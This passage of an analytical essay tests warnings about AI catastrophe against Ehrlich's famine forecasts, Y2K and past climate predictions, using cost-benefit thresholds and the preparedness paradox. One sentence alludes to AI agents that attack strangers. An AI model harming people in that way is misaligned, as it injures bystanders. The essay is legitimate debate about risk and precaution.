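Suppose a catastrophe would destroy $20 trillion, somewhat less than a fifth of what the world produces in a year. A $10 billion precaution, perhaps a large programme of outside testing and better security, would pay for itself if the probability of the catastrophe were above 0.05%. The 1.9% figure is nearly forty times that. A $5 trillion precaution, perhaps a long halt to AI development, would pay for itself only above 25%, so it would not be worth the money at 1.9% or at Hubinger's 10%. If a precaution works only half the time, both thresholds double.

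So the last step of the argument does not follow, because a warning that is 98% likely to be false can still justify a cheap precaution many times over. But on the same figures, a 10% chance of catastrophe would not justify the most expensive measure some AI risk researchers ask for.

Some critics reply that the bad record of forecasting is itself a reason to ignore small probabilities. *red teaming existential risk from ai*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues for dismissing low-confidence long-range forecasts, and asks how much individual liberty people should give up to reduce the risk. The computer scientist Peter Bentley similarly thinks that predictions about the future, even by world experts, are almost always completely wrong. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that this ought to make him favour preparation. They have a point, because "AI will turn out fine" is also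 a long-range forecast. If nobody can forecast, the probability of disaster is unknown, so critics can't assume it is low.

A better reply is that precautions cost more than their advocates admit. Lewis fears that if governments turn the many proposed norms for responsible AI into law, they will stifle economies and harm the less well-off more than elites. Delay could also hold back medical treatments, in which case *C* includes lives as well as money. This is a serious argument against a halt, and advocates of one should estimate *C*. The argument is much weaker against testing and security, and Lewis doesn't estimate the cost of either.

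The other good reply concerns *L*, the size of the loss. Human extinction would cost far more than $20 trillion, and the threshold falls as the loss grows. If the loss is $1,000 trillion, even the $5 trillion precaution is worth taking when the probability is above 0.5%. Yampolskiy treats the loss as infinite, arguing that the mathematics seems to count against scepticism if one multiplies even the tiniest probability by "the infinite value of the Universe". But an infinite loss reduces the threshold to zero, so any precaution at any price is worth taking against any scenario that is not strictly impossible. This is the reasoning of Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward in heaven makes it prudent to believe in God however unlikely God's existence may be.

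The same trick also works against slowing AI down. Yampolskiy suggests elsewhere in the same paper that a safe superintelligence might solve all the other threats to humanity's existence. If so, there is a tiny chance that slowing AI down would cause an infinite loss too, and the calculation becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention Pascal's wager in two footnotes and concede that it is too weak to convince.

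Critics are right to reject arguments of this kind, and the remedy is to keep the loss finite and ask for evidence for the probability. Alexander writes that nobody has a good theory of where the extremes begin, and how small a probability must be before people can ignore it is an open question. But 1.9% is not extreme. Homeowners insure against fires that strike perhaps one house in several hundred each year, and a finite loss is enough to justify the premium.

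## The Population Bomb: a forecast that failed

*The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) is the best example for critics who argue from failed predictions. Paul Ehrlich, a respected biologist at Stanford University, gave dates and numbers, and he overestimated famine deaths in the 1970s by a factor of at least forty. Governments that shared his fear did serious harm when they acted on it, which gives critics a second reason to cite him.

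### What Ehrlich predicted

The book begins by saying that the battle to feed humanity is over. It predicts, without conditions, that hundreds of millions of people will starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing can prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. A year earlier, in a *New Scientist* article quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), Ehrlich had predicted the famines over a longer period, between 1970 and 1985. The book also concedes that the optimists might be right, in which case the misery of 1968 would merely continue for another two decades, but Ehrlich thought most of the evidence was against them.

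Ehrlich grew bolder as he became famous. Major newspapers ignored the book for months. Then in February 1970 Johnny Carson invited him onto the *Tonight Show*, thousands of viewers wrote in, and the paperback rose quickly up the best-seller lists, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. That year he told CBS News that "the end", when the planet could no longer support humanity, would come within 15 years. He also forecast that within a decade at least 100 to 200 million people a year would be starving to death, and that by 1985 enough would have died to cut the world's population to about 1.5 billion. Ridley (2026) quotes both of these forecasts in *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong — But He Still Changed the World*.

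*The Population Bomb* also contains three fictional scenarios set in the 1970s and 1980s, which Ehrlich labelled "just possibilities, not predictions". In one, food shortages lead to a war with China, and fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. In another, a nuclear war leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. Quoting these as forecasts is unfair. Ridley makes a similar mistake when he writes that Ehrlich warned that American life expectancy would fall to 42 by 1980. That figure comes from "Eco-Catastrophe!", a fictional history of the future that Ehrlich published in the magazine *Ramparts* in 1969.

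But the "scenario" label excuses less than Ehrlich later claimed. The wars and politics differ across his three scenarios, but all three include famine. Even in the third, which he called cheerful, as many as half a billion people starve, and he challenged readers to write a more optimistic one.

### What happened

Terrible famines struck Bangladesh, Cambodia, parts of Africa and other places in the 1970s, but the world death rate fell. Smithsonian magazine cites the economist Stephen Devereux's widely accepted count of four to five million famine deaths over the decade, most of them due to war.

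| Measure | Around 1968 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.5 billion | 4.4 billion in 1980; 8.3 billion in 2026 |
| Births per woman | About 5 | Between 2 and 2.5 today |
| Food supply per person per day | About 2,360 kilocalories (mid-1960s) | About 2,800 kilocalories (late 1990s) |
| People going hungry | About 1 in 4 | About 1 in 10 by 2018 |

Ehrlich's arithmetic about population was good, at least at first. He thought the world's population was doubling about every 37 years, so *t* years after 1968 it should have been

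3.5 × 2^(*t*/37) billion.

For 1980 this gives 4.4 billion, which is correct. Falling birth rates therefore can't explain why the famines forecast for the 1970s didn't happen. They matter for the later decades, because the same curve gives more than 10 billion people for 2026, while Wein (2026) puts the actual figure at 8.3 billion. Wein also cites a United Nations projection that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Several governments now worry about having too few people. Moss (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, lists Singapore, China and South Korea among the countries with shrinking workforces and very low fertility.

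### Why the forecast failed

Ehrlich's big mistake was about food. He called new varieties of wheat and rice a hopeful sign but thought it was too early to count on them. He preferred the judgment of specialists such as Louis Bean, who thought India's grain harvest had reached its maximum at 93 to 95 million tons in 1967–68. Three years later India harvested about 108 million tonnes, and by the end of the 1970s about 130 million.

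Retro Report gives much of the credit to Norman Borlaug, an American plant scientist who bred high-yielding, disease-resistant crops. Farmers who planted the new seeds with more fertiliser and irrigation got far more grain from the same land, a change known as the Green Revolution. Indian farmers more than doubled their wheat harvest between 1966 and 1971.

Ehrlich's model did not account for this kind of adaptation. He took rising food prices in poor countries as a sign of approaching crisis. They were one, but higher prices also give farmers a reason to dig wells and buy fertiliser. The Washington Free Beacon's *Insect-ifying Humanity* traces the error to Ehrlich's real field of expertise, butterflies. A butterfly population crashes when it outgrows its food supply because butterflies, unlike people, can't breed better plants.

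The joke about butterflies doesn't apply to Bean, who did not study them. Ehrlich wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever". He may have been right about 1971, when India still imported some grain, but by the end of the decade the country had built up large stocks. His example is a reason for caution about relying on the agreement of insiders, as he did and as some people do when they cite the fears of AI developers.

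Ehrlich also misread what he saw in Delhi. The book's best-known scene is a taxi ride through a crowded slum there in 1966, which gave him "the feel of overpopulation". According to Smithsonian magazine, Delhi then had about 2.8 million inhabitants, compared with about 8 million in Paris, and it was growing mainly because migrants were coming in the hope of factory jobs.

The book could hardly have prevented the famines by alarming people into action, because Borlaug began his work in Mexico in the 1940s and Indian farmers were sowing his wheat before the book came out. Earlier warnings may deserve some credit, since older fears of hunger had helped that research get funding. Ehrlich had also said that crash programmes would not be enough.

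### The wager over five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, and in 1980 he offered to bet on it. His opponents could pick any raw materials and any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a term of ten years. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal. Simon would pay them the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and they would pay him if the cost was lower. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the inflation-adjusted price of the metals fell to about $424, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

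Simon was lucky in the decade the bet covered. Metals were expensive in 1980, a deep recession followed, and the price of tin collapsed in 1985 when a producers' cartel ran out of money. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet from other starting years since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than 60% of the time. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the original bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. Over longer periods, however, the evidence favours Simon. Mark Perry, another economist, found that inflation-adjusted commodity prices clearly trended downward between 1934 and 2013.

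World population grew in all of these periods, while prices rose in some and fell in others, so one decade of metal prices is very weak evidence of whether there are too many people. James Lewis, in his essay for CSIS, recommends Paul Sabin's history of the wager, *The Bet*, as an account of misplaced fears, but Sabin criticises both Ehrlich and Simon for overconfidence. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and cropland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy.

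None of this rescues the famine forecast, which was about food and would have failed whatever happened to the price of tin.

### Ehrlich's defence

Ehrlich never accepted that the book had been basically wrong. His wife Anne had helped write it, though the publisher left her name off the cover. They answered their critics in *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009), arguing that the original book's basic message had become even more important. They admit that the famines were smaller than they had expected, and that the Green Revolution raised harvests faster than most experts had thought likely. But they estimate that perhaps 300 million people had died of hunger and hunger-related diseases since 1968.

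That number represents a continuing tragedy, but it is a poor defence because it doesn't show the enormous increase in deaths that the 1968 book predicted. It averages about 7.5 million deaths a year over four decades, including people who died of disease because they were underfed. The book had already put deaths from starvation alone at 3.5 million or more a year.

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, according to Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), and the obituaries reopened the argument. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, stresses his belief that scientists had a responsibility to speak out. Even Moss grants that his concerns about resources and pollution were influential. Some of those concerns have held up better than his famine forecasts. For example, the book warned that the insecticide DDT was building up in wildlife,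 and the United States banned most uses of it in 1972. Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), in *Nature*, makes a more serious charge than bad forecasting. It says that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies.

### The cost of acting on a false alarm

In the last chapter of *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich uses a version of Pascal's wager to address the possibility that he was wrong. If he was right, population control would save the world. If he was wrong, he wrote, people would "still be better fed, better housed, and happier", so he saw no net harm in taking the precaution.

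Efforts to limit population growth led to coercion in India and China. Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, ruled under a state of emergency between 1975 and 1977, and her son Sanjay drove a mass sterilisation campaign. Many states required people to be sterilised to get water, electricity, ration cards, medical care or a pay rise, and teachers could expel pupils whose parents had not complied. Smithsonian magazine reports more than eight million sterilisations in 1975 alone, though Indian government statistics put that peak in the year to March 1977. Robert McNamara, then head of the World Bank, praised India for finally dealing with its population problem. In China, the one-child policy led to perhaps 100 million coerced abortions.

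Ehrlich was less responsible for the campaigns in India and China than his harshest critics suggest, and both could easily have happened without *The Population Bomb*. His own book notes that India's official birth control programme dated from 1951, and President Lyndon Johnson was using food aid to press India on population before the book appeared. The World Bank and large private organisations promoted and funded such programmes in many countries. China's policy owed more to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had picked up European computer models of population and resources.

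But Ehrlich is not blameless either. The book calls for population control in the United States "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". When an Indian minister proposed sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich wrote that America should have pressed India to go ahead and should have offered helicopters and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause". Smithsonian's article notes in his favour that he did not advocate the programmes' brutality, but it is hard to see how anyone could have carried out that plan without brutality.

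The coercion was probably unnecessary as well. Fertility in the Indian state of Kerala, which relied on schooling and health care, fell from about 3 births per woman in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991. In China, under the one-child policy, it fell from 2.8 to 2.0 over the same period.

This is the critics' strongest point, and it holds whether the forecast was careless or reasonable. Someone who believes that hundreds of millions will die can justify almost anything to prevent it. The danger is greatest when the harm falls on other people, as it did on poor Indians.

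### From Ehrlich to Yudkowsky and Coxon

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) applies this lesson to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just argued in *Time* that the most likely result of building superhuman AI is that everyone dies. The Pessimists Archive essay appeared shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. It argues that delay would kill people whom AI-assisted drugs could have saved, and it describes Yudkowsky's willingness to have governments destroy rogue data centres by airstrike as having "grim echoes" of forced sterilisation. An airstrike is coercive, and anyone who proposes one should say who might die in it. But a six-month pause on some training runs is much less coercive than forced sterilisation.

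The essay is less convincing when it calls both men fatalists who think there is nothing to do but wait for death, because both proposed policies in response to the dangers they predicted. Ehrlich wanted a worldwide programme of population control, and Yudkowsky wanted governments to track every advanced AI chip.

Three years later, in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) placed Ehrlich's 1970 starvation forecast beneath a line that has Coxon saying AI "can kill us all by the end of the decade", though the editorial later quotes his actual post. It also cites Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. Carter's warning is more comparable to Ehrlich's than to Coxon's. Proven reserves include only oil that companies have already found and can profitably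 extract, so they grow when people look for more, much as harvests grew.

Many AI forecasts extend a growth curve, as Ehrlich's did. He was an unusually good performer on television, and Coxon's resignation post drew an enormous audience on X, so in both cases the public heard the most dramatic voices first. Some AI warnings, like his, also come with dates. Yudkowsky once said that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which most of them would reach around 2028.

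Pessimists Archive asks at what date Yudkowsky would admit to being wrong. It quotes a similar question about Ehrlich from Stewart Brand, his former supporter, who asked how many years the world must go on not ending before a forecaster doubts the reason it was supposed to end. The question is fair, and Ehrlich had no good answer. In his mid-80s he still described the fall in hunger as a temporary reprieve. Yudkowsky's claim in *Time* is harder to attach a date to because it is conditional on someone building superhuman AI, whereas Ehrlich said the famines would come whatever anyone did. Others in the dispute give odds instead of certainties, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) summarizes as "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher".

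The most important difference between the two cases is the role of human ingenuity. Simon told *Wired* in 1997, in an interview that Retro Report quotes, that food supply had historically grown at least as fast as population. Ehrlich's forecast left out human ingenuity, which in his case made the world safer. With AI, ingenuity produces both the hazard and the safeguards, so the outcome depends on which develops faster. The incentives also differ. When grain was scarce, a farmer who grew more of it made money, but an AI company that stops to repair a badly behaved model may fall behind a rival. Critics can reply that the market also rewards some safety work, because customers don't want agents that attack strangers. If they could show that this incentive is strong enough, it would play the role that Borlaug's wheat played in helping to avert famine.

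## Y2K: a warning followed by repairs

Y2K was the fear that computers around the world would fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs beforehand, and the date passed without major disruption. Many people now remember the warnings as a false alarm, but because the repairs came first, the lack of disruption doesn't discredit them in the way that the absence of the predicted famines discredited Ehrlich's.

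### Two missing digits

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so 1965 became 65. Programs calculated a person's age by subtracting the birth year from the current year. For someone born in 1965, this gave 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999 but 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000. Programs that sorted records by date or checked whether a card had expired could also go wrong, because 00 comes before 99.

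Some errors appeared years before 2000. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, who was 104, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88". Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on Y2K, tells her story in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017).

Programmers could repair the fault by expanding every year to four digits, or by a cheaper method called windowing, in which a program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Finding all the dates was harder. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Similar chips were embedded in equipment from lifts to power stations, and nobody knew how many of them depended on the year.

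Forecasts of the damage varied widely. A few writers expected civilisation to collapse. In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, chair of the US Senate's Y2K committee, said he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. A month later the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson gave a 5% chance of serious disruption to Britain as a whole, 15% for lesser disruption, 60% for indirect harm from business failures abroad, and 20% for no measurable damage to the economy. Shortly before 2000, the International Y2K Cooperation Center, set up under the United Nations, forecast many errors with a "moderate" combined effect, according to E-Commerce Times.

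John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's Y2K response, said it had been clear in early 1998 that the world as we knew it would end if nobody did more than they had already done. His forecast was conditional, and people did much more, so the quiet outcome can't show whether he was right.

### The bill and the breakdowns

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on Y2K. Other estimates ran as high as $225 billion. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, acknowledges that the often-repeated world total of $500 billion came from a *Newsweek* journalist. Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion and says the evidence for it is poor.

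The committee's list of failures fills a dozen pages, though its staff could not verify each one. Most were trivial. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down, and taxi meters failed in China. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for renting *The General's Daughter* for 100 years. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, but that number seems too high, since the committee's list mostly describes minor faults in monitoring and other non-safety systems.

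A few failures were serious. A botched Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In Britain, a computer system used by nine hospitals began to miscalculate women's ages in January 2000. As a result, more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome screening results, and women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Nobody discovered the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

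### Why a quiet January proves little

A warning that leads people to prevent a harm looks mistaken afterwards, because the harm did not occur. This is called the preparedness paradox. Y2K is a standard example, but whether it is a good one depends on how much harm the repairs prevented.

January 2000 would have been quiet whether the Y2K danger was large and the repairs removed it or the danger was always small. The probability of a quiet January is close to 1 on both accounts, so by Bayes' rule the quiet outcome alone gives no reason to prefer either. It does count heavily against people who had expected a collapse despite the repairs.

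Anyone who sells a precaution can abuse the paradox by claiming credit when nothing happens. Judging what the repairs achieved requires evidence from unrepaired systems, either in tests before 2000 or in places that did little to prepare.

### What testers found

Engineers could easily test for the problem by setting a clock forward and watching what happened. When Chrysler did this at a Michigan assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks used to calculate wages stopped working. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Visa found that about a tenth of card machines could not handle cards expiring after 1999.

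A date error unrelated to Y2K shows the damage an unrepaired fault could do in a factory. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, software at an aluminium smelter subtracted 366 from 366 and could not handle the result, zero. The system shut down and damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time to override the system by hand.

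Real faults existed, and some would have been expensive, but they were rare among the controllers that the food company Kraft tested. Of 832 industrial controllers, 10% used dates, and about 4% of those 83 had a fault, or roughly three controllers. Kraft therefore had to test hundreds of working controllers for every faulty one. It had good reason to do so, because it must stop a production line and destroy the food if it can't trust the controls.

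According to the Senate committee, experts projected in late 1998 and early 1999 that 2–3% of embedded chips, the most frightening part of the problem, would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, which meant the experts had overestimated it by a factor of two thousand or more. On a British estimate of 7 billion embedded systems worldwide, the earlier projection implied at least 140 million failures, and the later rate implied about 70,000.

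The Senate committee nevertheless concluded that the effort was justified and the spending necessary, because testimony in 1998 and early 1999 had persuaded its members that inaction was too dangerous. The committee was right to judge the decision by what people knew at the time, since judging it only by the result would be outcome bias. But it had spent nearly two years urging organisations to act, and its report includes a section praising its own contribution. It did not compare the costs with the benefits or ask whether a cheaper programme would have been enough. So while its conclusion is good evidence that the danger was credible in 1998, it offers only weak support for the claim that the repairs were worth $100 billion.

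### Places that did little

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) makes the most thorough case against the spending. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, had argued in the press before 2000 that the fears were overblown. He thinks organisations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and dealt with other errors as they appeared, a policy known as "fix on failure". He concludes that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted, though he gives no percentage.

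His main evidence is that countries and firms that prepared late or hardly at all had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. American and Australian officials warned travellers about poorly prepared countries and planned to withdraw embassy staff from some of them. *World Bank, US State Dept. Warn Of Big Y2K Crisis* (Howard, 1999) reported that only 15% of 139 developing countries had taken steps to fix the problem, and that the State Department considered half of 161 countries to be at medium to high risk of failures in telecommunications, energy or transport. Those failures mostly did not happen. This was a forecasting error, and the preparedness paradox is no excuse for it unless the countries had prepared more than anyone realised.

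Repairing old business software for Y2K cost $1 to $2 per line in 1996, but Thomas says the price eventually fell to a few pennies as automated tools improved, so organisations that started late could catch up quickly. Software suppliers had also corrected products that customers everywhere used, and American multinationals had repaired their factories abroad. Motorola's $225 million budget covered overseas plants, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*. Other organisations turned their clocks back, which postponed the problem.

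Italy had also done some preparation. The International Y2K Cooperation Center divided each country's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, which it used as a rough measure of how much the country relied on digital technology.

| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Spending per telephone line |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | $38 |

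By this measure, Italy spent half as much as the United States in 1999, the only year the table covers. The Americans had started years earlier, and the research firm behind these figures put total US spending at $134 billion, so the full gap was probably much wider.

Underreporting also makes the comparison less reliable. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Organisations had little reason to publicise their mistakes and could have hidden small ones, such as a payroll error, though not a national power cut.

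Quiggin answers several of these objections. He calls it absurd to suggest that Italy had too few computers to be vulnerable, and points out that countries with older machines should have suffered more. He also asks why Australia didn't wait if late starters could borrow other people's solutions. A single country could have waited, but someone had to pay for the first tools before others could borrow them. His argument is stronger when applied to the checking of individual devices, because inspecting a lift in Sydney didn't help anyone in Italy.

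Small firms provide a better comparison than foreign countries, because they shared a language, suppliers and infrastructure with the large firms that prepared. The United States had more than 23 million small businesses, and many were not ready, but few reported trouble. Cambridge University, with more than a hundred departments and about thirty colleges, resembled a large collection of small firms. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) describes the university's survey of its own systems, which covered hospital equipment and particle accelerators as well as office computers. None of the bugs found would have seriously disrupted the university, even if ignored until January. For example, if an electronic door lock failed, somebody could fit a metal one in half an hour. Anderson published this three weeks before 1 January 2000, so he reached his conclusion without hindsight.

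Even so, a small firm that did nothing relied on banks, power companies and telephone networks that had made repairs. Its experience suggests that one more small firm's preparations would have added little, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the banks had done nothing too. "Fix on failure" also works only when somebody notices the failure, and the faulty Down's syndrome tests went unnoticed at first.

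### How much of the money was worth spending?

The sources don't provide enough information to calculate a percentage. Quiggin found no serious cost-benefit study by either the Australian or the American government, and organisations spent some of the money on new computers they would have needed anyway.

A rough calculation shows what such a study would have had to establish. Suppose the American repairs removed a 5% chance of a national breakdown. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds *C*/*L*, the cost of the precaution divided by the size of the loss. Spending $100 billion was therefore justified only if a breakdown would have cost more than $2 trillion, about a fifth of the country's annual output at the time. If spending $10 billion on the most critical systems would have removed the same risk, that threshold falls to $200 billion. Nobody measured the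 5%, and a higher figure would justify more spending.

The evidence supports thorough repairs at banks, utilities, hospitals and other places where a failure would have been dangerous or hard to reverse, but not the checks some organisations made on microwave ovens. Thomas, who defends the repairs, concedes that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat, and that some of the exaggeration served to get people's attention. Quiggin, writing 25 years later in *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, agrees that the work was a success for large organisations with critical systems. They disagree mainly about whether the rest of the checking was justified.

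Quiggin also explains why so few people argued for doing less. A manager who recommended "fix on failure" would get little credit for saving money but could lose a job or a lawsuit if something broke, while one who overspent could always say the precautions had worked. These incentives can make a warning look more widely accepted than it is.

### Y2K in arguments about AI

People began using Y2K against other warnings almost immediately. In *An echo of Y2K* (2009), Quiggin recalls that self-described climate sceptics mostly went along with the Y2K consensus beforehand, then regularly cited its failure afterwards. One Australian think tank started doing so on 15 January 2000.

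Y2K also comes up in disputes about AI. In an online argument in the autumn of 2025, a sceptic listed Y2K alongside a recent failed prediction of the Rapture as cases where doomers had been wrong, but added that cherry-picked examples on either side are a very poor way to judge a particular warning. Another participant replied that Y2K might have been harmless only because people acted on the warnings. Neither distinguished between the different forecasts. The prediction of chaos in unprepared countries failed, but the claim that important systems would malfunction without repairs held up, in some cases in actual tests. A fair tally of past warnings would count these separately and leave out Koskinen's forecast, because its condition was never met.

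Some people who worry about AI treat Y2K as a model to copy. In the blog post *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a specialist in software maintenance contrasts the worldwide repair effort with the poor response to Covid-19 and hopes that preventing an AI disaster will be more like Y2K. The post also explains that Y2K was easier because organisations could change a date to see what would happen if they did nothing, a repaired system stayed repaired, and the work had a definite end.

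AI has none of these advantages. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, Australian Treasury officials observed that the timing of Y2K was "known precisely", which gave firms time to plan. Nobody knows when AI might become dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, or whether it will. Engineers can test today's models, but they can't test the models of 2030 by setting a clock forward. There is also no agreed method of aligning a superintelligence that companies could use, even if they had the money. Bryan (2026), in *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, adds that nobody wanted the two-digit fault, whereas companies are making AI more powerful on purpose.

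Because engineers knew how to fix Y2K, critics can't infer from its harmless end that AI will turn out well, and AI risk researchers can't infer that a large enough effort will succeed. Bryan warns that AI safety work is heading toward the same result as Y2K, where successful prevention made the experts look foolish. That could happen, but AI risk researchers can't use the preparedness paradox to explain every year without a disaster. They would need to identify the precaution that worked and the harm it prevented, as Chrysler's engineers could.

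Anderson shows how a sceptic can use failed predictions well. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer salesmen claimed that the average firm could not survive long without its computers. In 1993 an IRA bomb in the City of London destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms, and reportedly none went out of business. The failed prediction was relevant to Y2K, which also threatened to leave firms suddenly without computers, but Anderson did not treat it as decisive. In 1996, partly in case Y2K led to chaos, he bought a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well. He became confident only after examining the university's systems, and in December 1999 he wrote that the well had broken and he was unsure whether he would bother to fix it.

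## Climate forecasts: what missed and what held

Climate forecasts are harder to judge as a group than Y2K predictions, which everyone could check on a single date. Thousands of people have made climate forecasts over more than fifty years, some much more carefully than others. Most of the failures that critics list are real, but they come mainly from individual scientists, politicians and newspapers. Computer models of global temperature did much better, as did the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, although one report contained a notorious error about glaciers.

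### Twenty-nine failed predictions

The best-known collection is the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Wrong Again*. The institute is a free-market think tank in Washington that opposes most climate regulation. Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy published the list in September 2019, while national leaders were attending Climate Week in New York, as The Washington Times (2019) noted. They write that none of the apocalyptic predictions had come true by its date, and that many came from people in respected positions. Most of the 29 entries are newspaper clippings. They can be sorted by who made the forecast:

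| Who made the forecast | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Climate models | 3 | More drought in the 1990s; many more hot days in Washington |
| Assessment reports | 0 | None |
| Individual scientists | 11 | Famine by 1975; the end of British snow; an ice-free Arctic by 2015 |
| Politicians, officials and campaigners | 8 | The Maldives under water by 2018; 50 days to save the planet |
| Newspapers, magazines and popular books | 7 | "Another Ice Age?"; a "Siberian" Britain by 2020 |

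A few entries could go in a different row, since reporters relayed most of the scientists' forecasts to the public. Three of the eleven forecasts are Ehrlich's, and none of those is about climate change. One of the three entries for models reads only "Climate Model Failure" and cites the institute.

Some of the listed predictions plainly failed. In 1988, an official in the Maldives, identified as Hussein Shihab in the Washington Free Beacon's *Top 10 Catastrophic Climate Predictions That Failed*, warned that the sea would cover the islands within 30 years. It rose by about 10 centimetres in that time. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, also had too high a best estimate, at about 6 centimetres per decade, but its range began at 3 and the actual rise was slightly above 3.

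Other entries look worse on the list than in their original sources. Ehrlich said in 1969 that everybody would disappear in a cloud of blue steam in 20 years "unless we're extremely lucky". The list omits that condition, though The Daily Signal prints it. The prediction of a "Siberian" Britain comes from a scenario that two consultants wrote for the Pentagon and called plausible but not the most likely outcome. The figure for hot days in Washington came from simulations with twice as much carbon dioxide in the air, a level the world has not reached. One of the ice age predictions is for 2070, so it can't have failed yet.

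Four more entries are deadlines for action. In 1989 a UN official said that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if governments did not reverse global warming by 2000, which the list shortens to seas that "obliterate" nations by 2000. Prince Charles gave the world eight years to act in 2009, Gordon Brown 50 days, and a French foreign minister 500 days in 2014. The fact that the world is still here doesn't refute these statements. But politicians who announce a last chance seldom say afterwards that it is too late, so listeners are right to discount the next such warning.

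The list also includes ozone depletion and acid rain, two problems that governments acted on. According to the entry on ozone, no great peril has been observed although the ozone hole remains. Science Feedback's *Scientists didn't announce impending environmental catastrophes every decade since the 1970s* cites a simulation in which, without the treaty that phased out the chemicals responsible, 17% of the world's ozone is lost by 2020 and 67% by 2065. A ten-year American research programme found that acid rain had damaged some lakes, streams and mountain forests, so the newspapers had exaggerated a real problem.

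### The ice age that few scientists predicted

Seven of the 29 entries forecast cooling. Critics often use them to argue that scientists once agreed on a coming ice age and then changed their minds. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) tested this claim by searching journals from 1965 to 1979 for papers about how the climate might change over the coming decades or century.

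| | Papers | Citations up to 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 325 |
| Neutral | 20 | 424 |
| Warming | 44 | 2,043 |

Sorting the papers required some judgment, because many made no forecast. A paper that only calculated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide counted as "warming", since everyone accepted that carbon dioxide was rising. Even with half the warming papers moved to the neutral row, warming papers would still outnumber cooling papers by three to one.

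The world had cooled slightly since the 1940s, mostly in the Northern Hemisphere, and a run of harsh winters prompted reporters to write about it. *Time*'s "Another Ice Age?", which is on the institute's list, named only one scientist with a view about the future, who thought the cooling might be temporary. The *New York Times* reported in 1975 that major cooling might be ahead, and a few months later it reported on a warming trend.

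One of the seven cooling papers belongs on the list. In 1971 S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that four times as much dust and smoke in the air could trigger an ice age. They overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide, and critics quickly pointed out the errors. Schneider helped correct the work within a few years and became a prominent voice on global warming.

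### Arctic ice, British snow and Himalayan glaciers

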